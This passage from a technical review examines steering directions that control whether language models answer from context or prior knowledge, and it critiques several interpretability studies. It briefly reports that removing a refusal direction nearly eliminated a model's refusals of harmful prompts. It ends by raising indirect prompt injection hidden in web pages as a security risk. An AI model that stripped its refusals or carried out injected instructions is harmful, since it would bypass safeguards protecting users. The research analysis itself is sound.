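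The signal also extends beyond a few neighbouring layers. SpARE edits layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, and *REAL* applied the same kind of vectors to three earlier layers as well. On NQ-Swap, the rate of prior answers was 26.6% without steering, 47.5% with SpARE's layers and 49.3% with the larger set. The rate of context answers was 77.7% with SpARE's layers and 80.2% with the larger set. The gains from the extra layers are not much bigger than the reported spread of about 1.2 to 1.6 points in each figure. Perhaps the layers largely repeat the same information, so editing three more adds little.

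### Similar control from different places

Lou and colleagues compared JuICE, SpARE and their own direction on NQ-Swap. The figures are percentages of responses containing only the intended source's answer.

| Model and steering target | Attention heads (JuICE) | Sparse features (SpARE) | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prior | 53.4 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prior | 53.3 | 49.2 | 54.6 |
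| Gemma-2-9B, prior | 78.4 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, prior | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, context | 54.5 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, context | 48.4 | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, context | 66.9 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, context | 58.3 | 55.9 | 60.2 |

(The paper credits JuICE to Jin and colleagues and their rival method, PH3, to Li and colleagues, which is the wrong way round. A mix-up in the results themselves is possible but there is no other sign of one.)

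The three methods differ by at most 7.6 points in every row. Successful steering is not enough to identify the mechanism, because the heads, the features and the direction would all qualify. At least some of them must influence the choice without being where the model makes it.

Proponents of a single deciding dimension can reasonably reply that both methods might work by moving the same coordinate, since heads write into the residual stream and SpARE adds a vector to it. A head whose effect reverses between prompts also fits this account, because it could push the coordinate up on one prompt and down on another. Lou and colleagues found that a direction fitted on one-sentence conflicts also shifted Llama's answers when the false claim came in a coherent paragraph. The same change of format reversed the effects of two of the leading heads in Gemma, so the direction may well be more stable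 than the components that write to it.

One could test this by applying JuICE or SpARE while holding the coordinate fixed. If the answers still changed, the method would be affecting the choice through something other than that dimension.

The rotation that Zhang and Lin measured doesn't settle whether one direction steers the choice without being its mechanism. Since the rotation didn't just cancel the correct answer, something less direct must suppress that answer. But the rotation includes everything the passage contributes, such as its topic and wording. A change in one coordinate could be part of the rotation, but the measurement doesn't show how large a part.

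### How a patch can work through an unused pathway

A more basic doubt concerns how Minder and colleagues found their subspace. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's output as if a feature had changed, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the feature. The swap may combine a part of the activation that has no effect on the output with a normally dormant pathway.

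An activation with three entries is enough to see how. Let w be 1 if the instruction is to use the context and −1 if it is to ignore it, and suppose that the network produces

h = (w, 0, w), and then computes the score 2h₂ + h₃.

A positive score gives "London" and a negative one gives "Paris". The first entry records the instruction but doesn't affect the score. The second can affect the score but is always 0 on ordinary prompts, so the score there depends only on the third entry and equals w.

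Now let u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the working entry. The target prompt says to ignore the context, so h = (−1, 0, −1), and the source prompt says to use it, so g = (1, 0, 1). Removing h's component along u leaves (−0.5, 0.5, −1), and adding g's component along u, (0.5, 0.5, 0), gives (0, 1, −1). The score is now 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the answer changes from "Paris" to "London".

The swap worked because the first entry differs between the two prompts, and u ties the second entry to it. Swapping either entry alone would do nothing, because later computation doesn't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Swapping along u uses the difference in the first entry to change the second, which normally stays fixed.

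This u also passes other tests that one might trust. Setting its coordinate to any value k makes the score √2k, whatever the instruction says, so steering works perfectly. The coordinate also separates the two instructions perfectly. Holding it at 0 brings the score to 0 on every prompt, which looks like proof that the model depends on it. Training u to change the answer, as Minder and colleagues did, does not rule out such a direction, because training rewards any direction that changes the answer.

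### The reply and a later critique

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They were defending distributed alignment search, the method that Minder and colleagues based theirs on.

A case of this kind is easy to construct. Let h = (w, −w, w), and let the score be the sum of the entries. The first entry records the instruction and feeds into the score, so it seems natural to say that it carries the instruction, although the second entry cancels it. But the first entry's direction is the sum of (½, ½, 0), along which activations never vary, and (½, −½, 0), which has no effect on the score, so it meets the definition of an illusion. This is the same network as before, apart from a change of axes and scale, and only the choice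 of axes makes one description look more suspicious than the other.

Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to that group's methods of training and evaluating directions. The reply is a stronger objection to the word "illusion" than to the warning. In both examples, the third entry alone would produce the answer on ordinary prompts, and an experimenter who knew only the effect of u would not discover this. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace patching but ask what further evidence it needs.

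Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) later made a broader critique in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They examined causal abstraction, which holds that a network implements an algorithm if changing its activations has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. Testing this requires a map of which activations correspond to which variable. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, sufficiently powerful maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a match found with such a map gives no information about the network.

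The map in the work on context and prior knowledge is a single dot product, u·h, which is close to the weakest map possible. It could easily have failed, so its success is informative, but interpreting that success depends on the assumption that the model encodes the intent along a line. If the model used a curve, or different lines for different kinds of question, the search would still return the best single line it could find, and that line would steer imperfectly. A more flexible map would fit better, but its success would be weaker evidence, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two. Moving from one dimension to two raises the same problem on a small scale, because two dimensions can always fit at least as well as one.

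### What an unused pathway would explain

In the fine-tuned Llama model, steering along the context-versus-prior subspace reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when the instruction was in the prompt. An unused pathway could explain the 83%, as the three-entry example shows. Minder and colleagues also found that models that are better at the task separate the two intents more widely along u. An unused pathway could explain this too, because a part of the activation that only records the instruction would show the same pattern. They also steered untuned versions of Llama with the same subspace. That result is compatible with an unused pathway as well, since the tuned and untuned models share most of what they learned in pretraining and could have inherited the same one.

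Other results are harder to explain this way. Minder and colleagues used the same two values, −6 and 6, for every question. Two fixed numbers can't encode "London" for one prompt and "Oslo" for another, so layers after the intervention must supply the answer. Even if u activates an otherwise unused pathway, that pathway must feed into some mechanism in those layers that can favour one source over the other.

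Minder and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on u. They replaced the entire attention output in layers 12 to 16 with the output from a run with the opposite instruction, and this was enough to switch the answer. Because they replaced whole outputs, they didn't select a direction that might tie unrelated parts of the activation together. When they switched the answer towards the context, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that earlier layers bring in the intent and later ones retrieve the answer accordingly. The experiment doesn't show that the intent occupies one dimension.

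Minder and colleagues steer Llama at layer 16, which also makes a strict version of the illusion less likely. In the example, only one calculation followed the intervention, so an entry could easily have no effect. Llama-3.1 8B has 16 more layers after that point, and all of them read from the residual stream. It would be surprising if none of them used the direction, although a direction they use only weakly could produce a milder form of the same problem.

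A direct check would split u into a part that strongly affects the later layers and a part that barely affects them. If the first part differed between the two instructions on ordinary prompts, and swapping it alone still changed the answers, the unused pathway would be a much less plausible explanation. Holding the coordinate constant would not be enough to decide this, because the misleading u in the example passes that test.

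Subtracting averages offers another check. An entry that is always 0 has the same average under both instructions, so it drops out of the difference. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 0, 2), which includes the working entry and leaves out the dormant one. Lou and colleagues built their direction by subtraction, so this objection applies less to their results, at least for moderate values of α. At α = 3, which they tried on some prompts, the push is three times the gap between the averages and may take the activation well outside its usual range. A separate problem is that their direction partly reflects whether the prompt contains a passage. Subtracting the averages for the two instructions, with the passage and question unchanged, would avoid both problems. If that vector steered about as well as the trained u, it would be much harder to argue that u works only through a pathway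 the model normally leaves unused.

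## Whether base and instruction-tuned models share the subspace

Minder and colleagues learned u in a fine-tuned Llama instruct model, then used it to steer the original instruct model and the base model. They suggest from these results that the subspace is fundamental to the model, and that different ways of learning the task all teach the model to set the subspace's value.

The idea that base and instruction-tuned models share the subspace combines three claims. The weakest is that setting the coordinate along the direction u steers both models. A stronger claim is that both models use u without this intervention, so that an instruction such as "Ignore the context" shifts the coordinate and later layers respond to the shift. The third is that u already had this role before instruction tuning, which only improved the model's use of it.

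Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. The later layers of a base model might respond when an experimenter sets the coordinate along u, even if nothing in the base model normally sets it. Instruct and fine-tuned models might both use u without intervention because instruction tuning gave it that role. Steering a base model therefore tests only whether u can change its behavior, not whether the model uses u on its own.

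### Steering the untuned Llama models

The untuned instruct model is very close to the model in which Minder and colleagues learned u. They fine-tuned on 2,048 examples with QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and they applied it only to the attention steps. The base model differs more because it also lacks Meta's instruction tuning.

Steering gave the untuned instruct model a pair accuracy of 73% without any examples in the prompt, well above its accuracy with a written instruction. When the prompt began with ten worked examples, the steered base model scored higher than it did with instructions, and higher than the steered fine-tuned model's 83%. Without examples, the steered base model scored 0%. Steering was also fairly ineffective in a base model given the same fine-tuning on conflicts.

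Steering lowers the score by 12 points (83% against 95%) in the fine-tuned instruct model, which follows the written instruction well, but helps models that follow it badly. These models may share the later machinery that responds to u but differ in how well they turn an instruction into a value along u. Setting the value by hand would then bypass the step the weaker models do badly. This would explain both the 73% and the success with ten examples, but not the two failures.

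Minder and colleagues attribute the 0% to the base model's lack of training in following instructions. The ten-example result supports this, since the weights and u are the same in both tests and only the prompt differs. But the 0% alone doesn't show whether the coordinate affects the base model. A steered model gets the same prompt under both intents, so if the coordinate had no effect, the two answers would be identical and pair accuracy would be zero. Pair accuracy would also be zero if the coordinate had a large effect but the model never produced a one-word answer.

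The prompt format makes the second possibility quite likely. Minder and colleagues used the chat template for base models as well as instruct models. Their queries are unfinished sentences, such as "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of", which a base model would complete if the text stopped there. The template inserts markers after the sentence to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. A model without chat training is less likely to continue the sentence after these markers. Running the test again in plain text would show how much of the failure comes from the template. Comparing the probabilities of "Paris" and "London" would also reveal a shift between the two, even if the model wrote something else.

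Ten examples repair the format, but they may also lead the base model to represent the choice between sources, which it might not do on an ordinary prompt. In the sample prompt that Minder and colleagues print, a passage in which Bamako is the capital of Lima appears twice. The answer is "Lima" after one instruction and "Mali" after the other. Several such pairs show the model that the right answer can come from either the passage or its prior knowledge.

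Even so, this is good evidence that some of the mechanism forms before instruction tuning. The base model was never instruction-tuned, so whatever in its later layers responds to u must come from pretraining. It remains open whether the base model itself uses u to represent which source to follow.

The fine-tuned base model is a more serious problem for the idea of a fundamental subspace. If fine-tuning teaches a model to set a coordinate that already exists, this model should have learned to set it, and u should steer the model well. It doesn't, and Minder and colleagues suggest this is because the model's weights are probably the furthest from those of the fine-tuned instruct model.

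Whether the fine-tuned instruct model is closer to the untuned base model or the fine-tuned one depends on how similar the two rounds of fine-tuning were. Let D be the change in weights from instruction tuning, and let Tᵢ and T_b be the changes from training the instruct and base models on conflicts. The fine-tuned instruct model differs from the untuned base model by D + Tᵢ, and from the fine-tuned base model by D + Tᵢ − T_b. If Tᵢ and T_b are unrelated, subtracting T_b increases the distance, as the explanation from Minder and colleagues requires. If the same training data produced similar changes, they would largely cancel, and the fine-tuned base model would be closer. Measuring the distances would settle this, but Minder and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis.

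There are at least two other explanations. The fine-tuned base model may have learned to represent the intent along a different direction or at a different layer, which would count against a single fundamental subspace. Alternatively, −6 and 6 may be the wrong coordinate values for this model. Trying other values would test the second explanation and take little compute. If none of them worked, learning a new u in the fine-tuned base model would test the first.

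### What the correlation shows

Evidence that the models use the subspace unaided comes from runs without steering. Minder and colleagues prompted each configuration of Llama (a version of the model plus a way of preparing it for the task) with written instructions. They averaged the coordinate u·h separately for the two intents, and the distance between the averages shows how far the instruction moves the coordinate. Across configurations, this distance had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy. The two intents lay far apart along u in configurations that did the task well and largely coincided in those that did it poorly.

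So in the better configurations, the written instruction moves the coordinate. But later layers may not use the coordinate, so the objection about unused pathways still applies.

The correlation of 0.908 across configurations is also weaker evidence than it seems. The configurations aren't independent, because they all descend from one pretrained model. Minder and colleagues also trained u in one of the best configurations to separate the same intents that the measure compares, so at least one point was almost certain to combine wide separation with high accuracy.

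If the configurations fall into a good group and a bad group, the difference between the groups can produce nearly all of the correlation. Here are six invented configurations:

| Configuration | Separation along u | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor A | 3 | 10 |
| Poor B | 2 | 20 |
| Poor C | 1 | 30 |
| Good A | 10 | 80 |
| Good B | 9 | 85 |
| Good C | 8 | 90 |

The correlation is 0.91, yet within each group accuracy falls as separation widens. A high correlation can therefore occur even when separation and accuracy are unrelated, or opposed, among models of similar ability. The distance between averages also does not reflect how much the coordinate varies from prompt to prompt. A gap of 4 separates the intents cleanly if the typical spread is 1, but hardly at all if it is 10.

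A better test would compare one model's successes and failures under the same instruction. The untuned instruct model often answers from the context when told to ignore it. If u only recorded the instruction, the coordinate along u would be roughly the same whether or not the model obeyed. If the coordinate was on the context side mainly when the model wrongly followed the context, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses u to choose. It wouldn't be conclusive, because something else could cause both the answer and the coordinate, but it would rule out the simplest alternative.

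### Gemma-2 and Mistral

Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. In each family, a u learned in the fine-tuned instruct model also steered the untuned instruct model, and it steered the base model when it was given ten examples. The correlation between separation and accuracy was above 0.87 in both families. The transfer is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Llama, although the doubts about the correlation apply here too.

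The distance between the setting for prior knowledge and the setting for context is 12 in Llama, 10 in Mistral and 250 in Gemma. The size of a coordinate depends on the overall scale of a model's activations, so Gemma's larger distance doesn't show that its preference is stronger. The midpoint of Gemma's two settings is 25, so zero isn't necessarily neutral. Comparing the families would require dividing each distance by the natural variation of the coordinate in that model.

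Asking whether Llama and Gemma have the same u also makes no sense, because the entries of their activation vectors don't correspond to one another. The claim that models share one subspace therefore applies only within a family. Across families, the evidence supports only the claim that each of the three has some direction that controls how far the model defers to its context.

### The same test with images

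Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, applied the method to multimodal models, using images as the context. These models convert an image into tokens that a language model processes along with the text. One image shows the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. The model receives an instruction either to consider only the image or to ignore the image, and then has to name what surrounds the tower.

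Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 such counterfactual items about an object's surroundings and similar circumstances, its color, the number of its parts, and relative size and weight. The six models are Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B), Qwen3.5 (4B and 9B) and Gemma-4 (E2B and E4B). Li and colleagues call them "vanilla" before fine-tuning on the benchmark, but all six are already instruction-tuned. The study therefore tests transfer from a fine-tuned model to an instruct model and does not test base models.

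A model might answer from prior knowledge because it failed to encode what was unusual about the picture. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pictures from three models' final-layer activations. They trained it only on real-world images, so it couldn't have learned the counterfactual content. When the original picture showed an animal with the wrong number of legs, the redrawn one also had the wrong number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the model. The activations therefore contained the information, but the models didn't use it in their answers and scored near zero on these images.

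Li and colleagues could not learn a direction in the untuned models because those models satisfied both intents too rarely. Instead, they fine-tuned each model on 1,136 items from one of the five categories, learned the direction u in the fine-tuned model, and applied it to the untuned one. They used validation items to choose the two coordinate values for each model.

An item counted as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the rival answer under both intents. The figures are pair accuracies averaged over the six models. In the text column, a sentence stating the same false fact replaced the picture.

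| Condition | Instruction in the prompt | Image (%) | Text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | Yes | 14.7 | 43.4 |
| Untuned model, random direction | No | 5.9 | not tested |
| Untuned model, learned direction | No | 37.7 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | Yes | 52.7 | 86.3 |

For images, the learned direction recovers about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning without changing the weights. Steering raised all six models' scores by 14.4 to 34.8 points. The paper lists only five steered scores for the six models, ranging from 33.9% to 45.9%; the missing score must be about 33.6% for the mean to be 37.7%. When Li and colleagues required the models to write the exact answer, the scores were lower but in the same order: 8.2% for the untuned models with instructions, 17.9% with steering and 35.9% after fine-tuning.

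Li and colleagues take the fact that random directions score 5.9%, below 14.7%, as a sign that a random direction disrupts the model. I think 14.7% is the wrong baseline, because it comes from prompts with instructions. If the control left the instructions out, as the otherwise identical set-up implies, a random direction that did nothing would score zero, because the model would receive the same prompt twice. The fair comparison is between 5.9% and 37.7%, and it strongly favors the learned direction.

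When steering fails, it usually leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged. Steered models were right on 54.7% of items when pushed towards the image and on 77.6% when pushed towards prior knowledge. They were right both times on 37.7%, so they were right at least once on 94.6% (54.7 + 77.6 − 37.7) and wrong both times on 5.4%. An item can be wrong both times only if steering moved the model's preference the wrong way. On the remaining 56.9%, the model preferred the same answer under both settings. The same calculation for the untuned models with written instructions gives 85.2% with no change of preference and 0.1% with a change in the wrong direction. Steering therefore changes the preference on more items than written instructions do, but still on fewer than half.

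The gap between images and text comes almost entirely from failures to follow the context. Without steering, the models were about equally good at ignoring a picture (68.9%) and ignoring a sentence (69.5%), but they followed a sentence 73.9% of the time and a picture only 45.7%. In all three families, the larger model had the wider gap in pair accuracy. For Qwen3.5, the gap grew from 18.0 to 55.8 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sentence states the answer while the model may have to count or infer it from the picture, so Li and colleagues treat the text scores as an upper bound.

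Steering raises the image score by 23.0 points and the text score by only 9.9, which narrows the gap between them. This fits the Llama results, where setting the coordinate by hand helped most when the model made poor use of the instruction.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of images, also found that steering could move answers in both directions. It used pictures such as a blue strawberry. The models' predictions reflected prior knowledge in the earlier layers and shifted towards the picture in the middle to late layers, where they usually matched it. Li and colleagues found the same default to the image for color and size, but a default to prior knowledge in the other three categories. A model's default source therefore depends on the kind of question, even if one direction can shift its answers on every kind.

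Li and colleagues are more cautious than Minder and colleagues about what transfer to an untuned model means. They describe u as "learned rather than pre-existing" and say they don't claim the untuned model was already steerable. Minder and colleagues take their 73% as a sign that the capability was already present in the instruct model and only needed activating.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Steering didn't change the untuned models' weights, so the layers that respond to u must have been able to do so before the fine-tuning on conflicts. The caution is therefore excessive about whether the untuned models could be steered, but justified about whether they used u without steering. Fine-tuning may have been what first made a model move its own activations along u, and successfully steering the untuned model can't rule that out.

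### What instruction tuning does to other directions

Research on other behaviors shows that a direction can transfer to a base model that doesn't itself have the same direction. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) learned directions separately in base models, models with supervised fine-tuning only, and instruct models. Their main models included the Llama-3.1 8B base and instruct models that Minder and colleagues studied. They compared the directions by measuring their cosine similarity and by applying each one to the other models.

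The direction for truthfulness is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. It was very similar in all three versions of Llama. When used to push the instruct model's judgement between "TRUE" and "FALSE", the base model's direction had an effect within 0.04 of that of the instruct model's own direction on all six datasets, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. On this evidence, the representation of truthfulness comes from pretraining and survives instruction tuning almost unchanged.

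For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from the two later models. When Du and colleagues added the instruct model's own direction on harmless prompts, the instruct model refused all of them, but it refused only 8% when they added the base model's direction. Removing the instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. However, a refusal direction from an instruct model does work in the base model.

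Minder and colleagues tested whether the context-versus-prior subspace transfers, but only from a tuned model to less tuned ones. An instruct model's refusal direction also works in the base model, yet the base model has a quite different refusal direction of its own, which doesn't work in the instruct model. The subspace's transfer to less tuned models therefore doesn't show whether deference to context follows the same pattern as refusal or is like truthfulness, where base and tuned models share one direction.

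(The refusal comparison has a weakness of its own. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful prompts, so the difference between its averages may mostly reflect the subject of the prompts. A direction for the choice between sources would run into the same difficulty in a base model that rarely switches sources on request.)

Du and colleagues also found that instruction tuning hardly changes where a model stores facts. They mapped which layers and tokens mattered for judging simple statements, and the maps for the base and instruct versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher. Base and instruct models therefore probably retrieve prior knowledge in much the same places, which may help a shared direction work in both. This finding doesn't show that they choose between prior knowledge and context in the same way.

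### Changes in how far models rely on context

Instruction tuning can also change how much a model relies on its context by default. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a result from *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal et al., 2024). If many fine-tuning examples have answers the model already knows, training reinforces its reliance on prior knowledge, because the model can reduce its errors without reading the context.

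*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that instructions that depend on a supplied text were rare in three very different tuning datasets, and proposed that models learn from this to give less weight to the user's text. Marking the context-dependent examples during training improved performance on tasks that need the context. Fine-tuning on other data can have the opposite effect. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to the supplied text, but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%.

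Training could produce all of this without a new direction, by shifting the usual value of the coordinate. The model would then start closer to prior knowledge but respond to the same steering. Training could also rotate the direction, or weaken the link between the coordinate and the answer. All three would change behavior in much the same way. To detect a shift in the usual value, one could measure u·h on identical prompts without instructions, in the base model and at several points during instruction tuning. Repeating the steering at each point would show whether the link had weakened.

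### Learning the direction separately in each model

Detecting a rotation requires learning u separately in the base and instruct models, without using the fine-tuned model, and comparing the results. This would be the most direct test of whether the subspace existed before instruction tuning, but neither Minder and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran it. Lou and colleagues learned their direction without fine-tuning, but their main experiments use only instruction-tuned models.

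Learning the direction u is harder in base models because it requires examples that a model answers correctly under both intents, and untuned models produce few of them. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt should help the base model produce enough. The instruct model should get the same ten, in the same plain-text format, so that any difference between the directions comes from the weights. Subtracting the average activations for one instruction from those for the other could also give a direction, without any training.

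The cosine between the two directions needs a baseline. Activations in Llama-3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance, but 91% of each direction's squared length would still be perpendicular to the other. Learning u several times in a single model, from different random starts, would show how high a cosine to expect. Li and colleagues repeated their training from three random starts and got almost the same pair accuracy each time, but this doesn't show that the learned vectors were similar, because different vectors can steer equally well.

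The next test is to steer each model with the other model's direction. If the cosine between the two directions is close to the value for repeated runs in one model, and the base model's direction steers the instruct model as well as the instruct model's own, the subspace very likely predates instruction tuning. If the cosine is low and only the instruct model's direction transfers, deferring to context would resemble refusal. A low cosine with good transfer both ways would suggest that several directions can control the choice, and that u from the fine-tuned model is only one of them.

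## Whether deferring to context is the same as following instructions

A prompt can contain a claim, such as "The capital of France is London", or a request, such as "Answer in lower case". A model defers to its context when it accepts the claim, and it follows an instruction when it carries out the request. A direction that increased the influence of everything in the prompt would make the model do both more often, and an experiment that measured only one would not detect the effect on the other.

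Deferring to context is not the same as following instructions. Suppose a passage gives the answer "London" to a question that the model would otherwise answer with "Paris". If the instruction is "Ignore the passage", a model that answers "London" defers to the passage but disobeys the instruction, while answering "Paris" would obey it. If the instruction is to use only the passage, answering "London" does both.

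### What the instructions could have taught the direction

Minder and colleagues learned u from pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction, which is the main reason to suspect that u is linked to following instructions. But those pairs can't have taught u to represent obedience in general. The training used only questions that the model answered correctly under both instructions, so the model obeyed in both runs of every pair. A coordinate that measured obedience would have had about the same value in both runs, and swapping that value between them would not have changed the answer.

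The u learned from the pairs could still represent the content of one particular instruction. Setting the coordinate to −6 would then give the instruction "Ignore the context" without writing it. The fact that steering works after the instruction is removed from the prompt doesn't rule this out, because vectors for other instructions do too. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a separate vector for each of many instructions, such as writing in lower case or in German. On prompts that didn't contain the instruction, steering with its vector raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%.

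These vectors also transfer to base models, as u does. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors from the instruct model steered the base model better than the base model's own vectors did. So neither result distinguishes a switch between sources from an encoded instruction about sources. Minder and colleagues leave whether their subspace influences instruction-following to future work.

### Scores on IFEval and FollowBench

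Lou and colleagues used no instructions about sources when they built v, so v can't have encoded one. The evidence for a link between deferring to context and following instructions comes from two benchmarks that they call instruction-following controls. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or a banned word, and its strict scoring gives credit only if the response satisfies every instruction in the prompt. FollowBench's score is the average over six categories of constraint. Lou and colleagues applied the same v, taken from questions with false passages, to both benchmarks.

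| Benchmark and model | Unsteered | Random split | Steered with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 33.9 ± 1.1 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| IFEval, Qwen3-8B | 34.9 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.0 | 36.2 ± 1.3 |
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 29.2 ± 0.9 | 29.8 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 0.9 |
| IFEval, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25.1 ± 0.8 | 25.1 ± 0.9 | 29.4 ± 1.1 |
| FollowBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 ± 0.6 | 12.9 ± 0.5 | 14.9 ± 0.7 |
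| FollowBench, Qwen3-8B | 15.7 ± 0.5 | 15.7 ± 1.3 | 18.3 ± 0.9 |
| FollowBench, Gemma-2-9B | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 0.7 | 17.0 ± 0.8 |
| FollowBench, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 14.9 ± 0.4 | 14.9 ± 0.6 | 15.9 ± 0.8 |

All eight scores rise, but six of the gains are 1.4 points or less, about the size of the reported spread. Only Mistral's gain on IFEval and Qwen3's on FollowBench clearly exceed that spread. On FollowBench, the random split moved Llama's score by 1.6 points, four times as much as v did.

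Lou and colleagues don't define the ± values in these results, so it isn't clear what the spread measures. They sampled 500 IFEval prompts, and a single run with pass-or-fail scoring on that many prompts can only give a multiple of 0.2%. The scores of 34.9, 30.5 and 25.1 aren't multiples of 0.2, so they must be averages over several runs or come from a different number of prompts. Elsewhere, the paper gives Llama's IFEval gain as 3.0 points, although its scores imply 1.4.

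A gain of 1.4 points on 500 prompts is seven prompts. McNemar's test, which Stolfo and colleagues use for comparisons like this, compares the number of prompts that steering fixed with the number it broke. A net gain of seven is significant at the 5% level only if steering changed the outcome on nine prompts or fewer. Mistral's gain is about 21 prompts, which would be significant unless steering changed more than about 100 outcomes. Lou and colleagues don't report how many outcomes changed.

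Even a real gain might not come from following instructions better. By default, generation stopped after 200 tokens. If that limit applied here, any response that needed more tokens would fail, and steering could raise the score just by making responses shorter. The published examples also use a positive α, which is not explained. If a positive α means steering towards prior knowledge, these responses improved when steering pushed the model away from its context, which is the opposite of what we would expect if deferring to context and following instructions were linked.

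(There is an excuse for small gains, too. Lou and colleagues edit only the last token of the prompt, while Stolfo and colleagues steer at every token, because models tend to drift from an instruction as a response gets longer.)

Other methods in the same comparison make it harder to equate deference with obedience. ContextFocus raised Llama's context answers on NQ-Swap slightly more than v did, but Llama's IFEval score was 33.4%, against 33.6% without steering. JuICE, which steers through attention heads, also raised context answers in all four models but lowered their IFEval scores by 1.3 to 2.6 points. JuICE may simply have damaged the responses, but ContextFocus seems to have changed Llama's deference without changing its obedience much.

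The best evidence for a link comes from MemoTrap, where the context is itself an instruction. In one prompt, the model is told to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". When Lou and colleagues steered Llama with the v from NQ-Swap, the share of completions that followed the instruction rose from 30.0% to 53.3%. The gains were smaller in Qwen3 (5.3% to 13.4%) and Gemma (16.2% to 20.2%).

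To follow a MemoTrap instruction, the model has to avoid a familiar ending. Most IFEval instructions, such as a request for four bullet points, don't conflict with anything the model has memorised. This difference may explain why the same direction helps Llama so much more on MemoTrap. If so, the direction weakens the influence of memory relative to the prompt, which helps the model follow an instruction only when memory interferes.

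### Directions for instruction-following itself

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) come closest to identifying an obedience direction. They trained linear probes to distinguish the activations of successful responses from those of failures. The probes generalised to new tasks, but their accuracy was close to chance on types of instruction they hadn't been trained on. Steering along the resulting direction worked slightly better than steering along random directions.

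Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general signal of instruction following across nine tasks, including word counts, JSON output and formal language. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on all nine tasks had an average accuracy of 0.72, while probes trained on single tasks averaged 0.76. That gap is small, but the single-task probes transferred poorly to unrelated tasks. When Rocchetti and Ferrara removed the information that the general probe relied on, most of the single-task probes lost little accuracy. They conclude that models coordinate many separate skills. However, the removal test only measures what probes can detect, so it doesn't show whether the model still follows instructions.

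They also found almost no signal about compliance between the end of the prompt and the start of the response, which is where both Minder and colleagues and Lou and colleagues intervene. This may reflect how they built their data rather than a difference between deference and obedience. They drew on existing datasets and text generated by language models, and paired prompts with both correct and incorrect responses. If the probed model didn't write those responses, its activations before a response couldn't have predicted whether the response would comply.

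If there is no general obedience direction, it makes sense to compare a context direction with the vectors for particular instructions. Stolfo and colleagues find these vectors by subtraction, as Lou and colleagues do, but they compare the same prompts with and without an instruction. For format instructions, they then replace the coordinate along the resulting direction, as Minder and colleagues do. The new value is the coordinate's average on prompts that contain the instruction.

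Much of the information in these vectors is about the content of the request. The JSON vector makes opening brackets more likely, and the German one does the same for words such as "die" and "im". Instructions to avoid a word produced a vector that made the word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted a vector for including it. A vector for "Ignore the passage", computed from prompts with and without that sentence, might similarly increase the model's use of the passage. This problem is less likely to affect Minder and colleagues' method because both of their instructions mention the context.

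Lou and colleagues cite this work and use the same 9B Gemma model, but they report no cosine between v and any instruction vector. A search found no such measurement elsewhere. It would be easy to make, but it needs a control. An instruction vector points towards prompts with an extra sentence, while v points away from prompts with an extra passage. Any component that reflects only the presence of extra text would therefore make their cosine negative, and steering towards context would look like following an instruction even if the two had nothing else in common. Repeating the subtraction with an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction would show how much of the cosine comes from the extra text.

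### Instructions inside documents

The distinction matters in practice when a document contains an instruction. An attacker can hide one in a web page that a model will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. If steering a model towards its context also made it carry out such instructions, a method for keeping answers faithful to documents would make the model less secure. Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of this.

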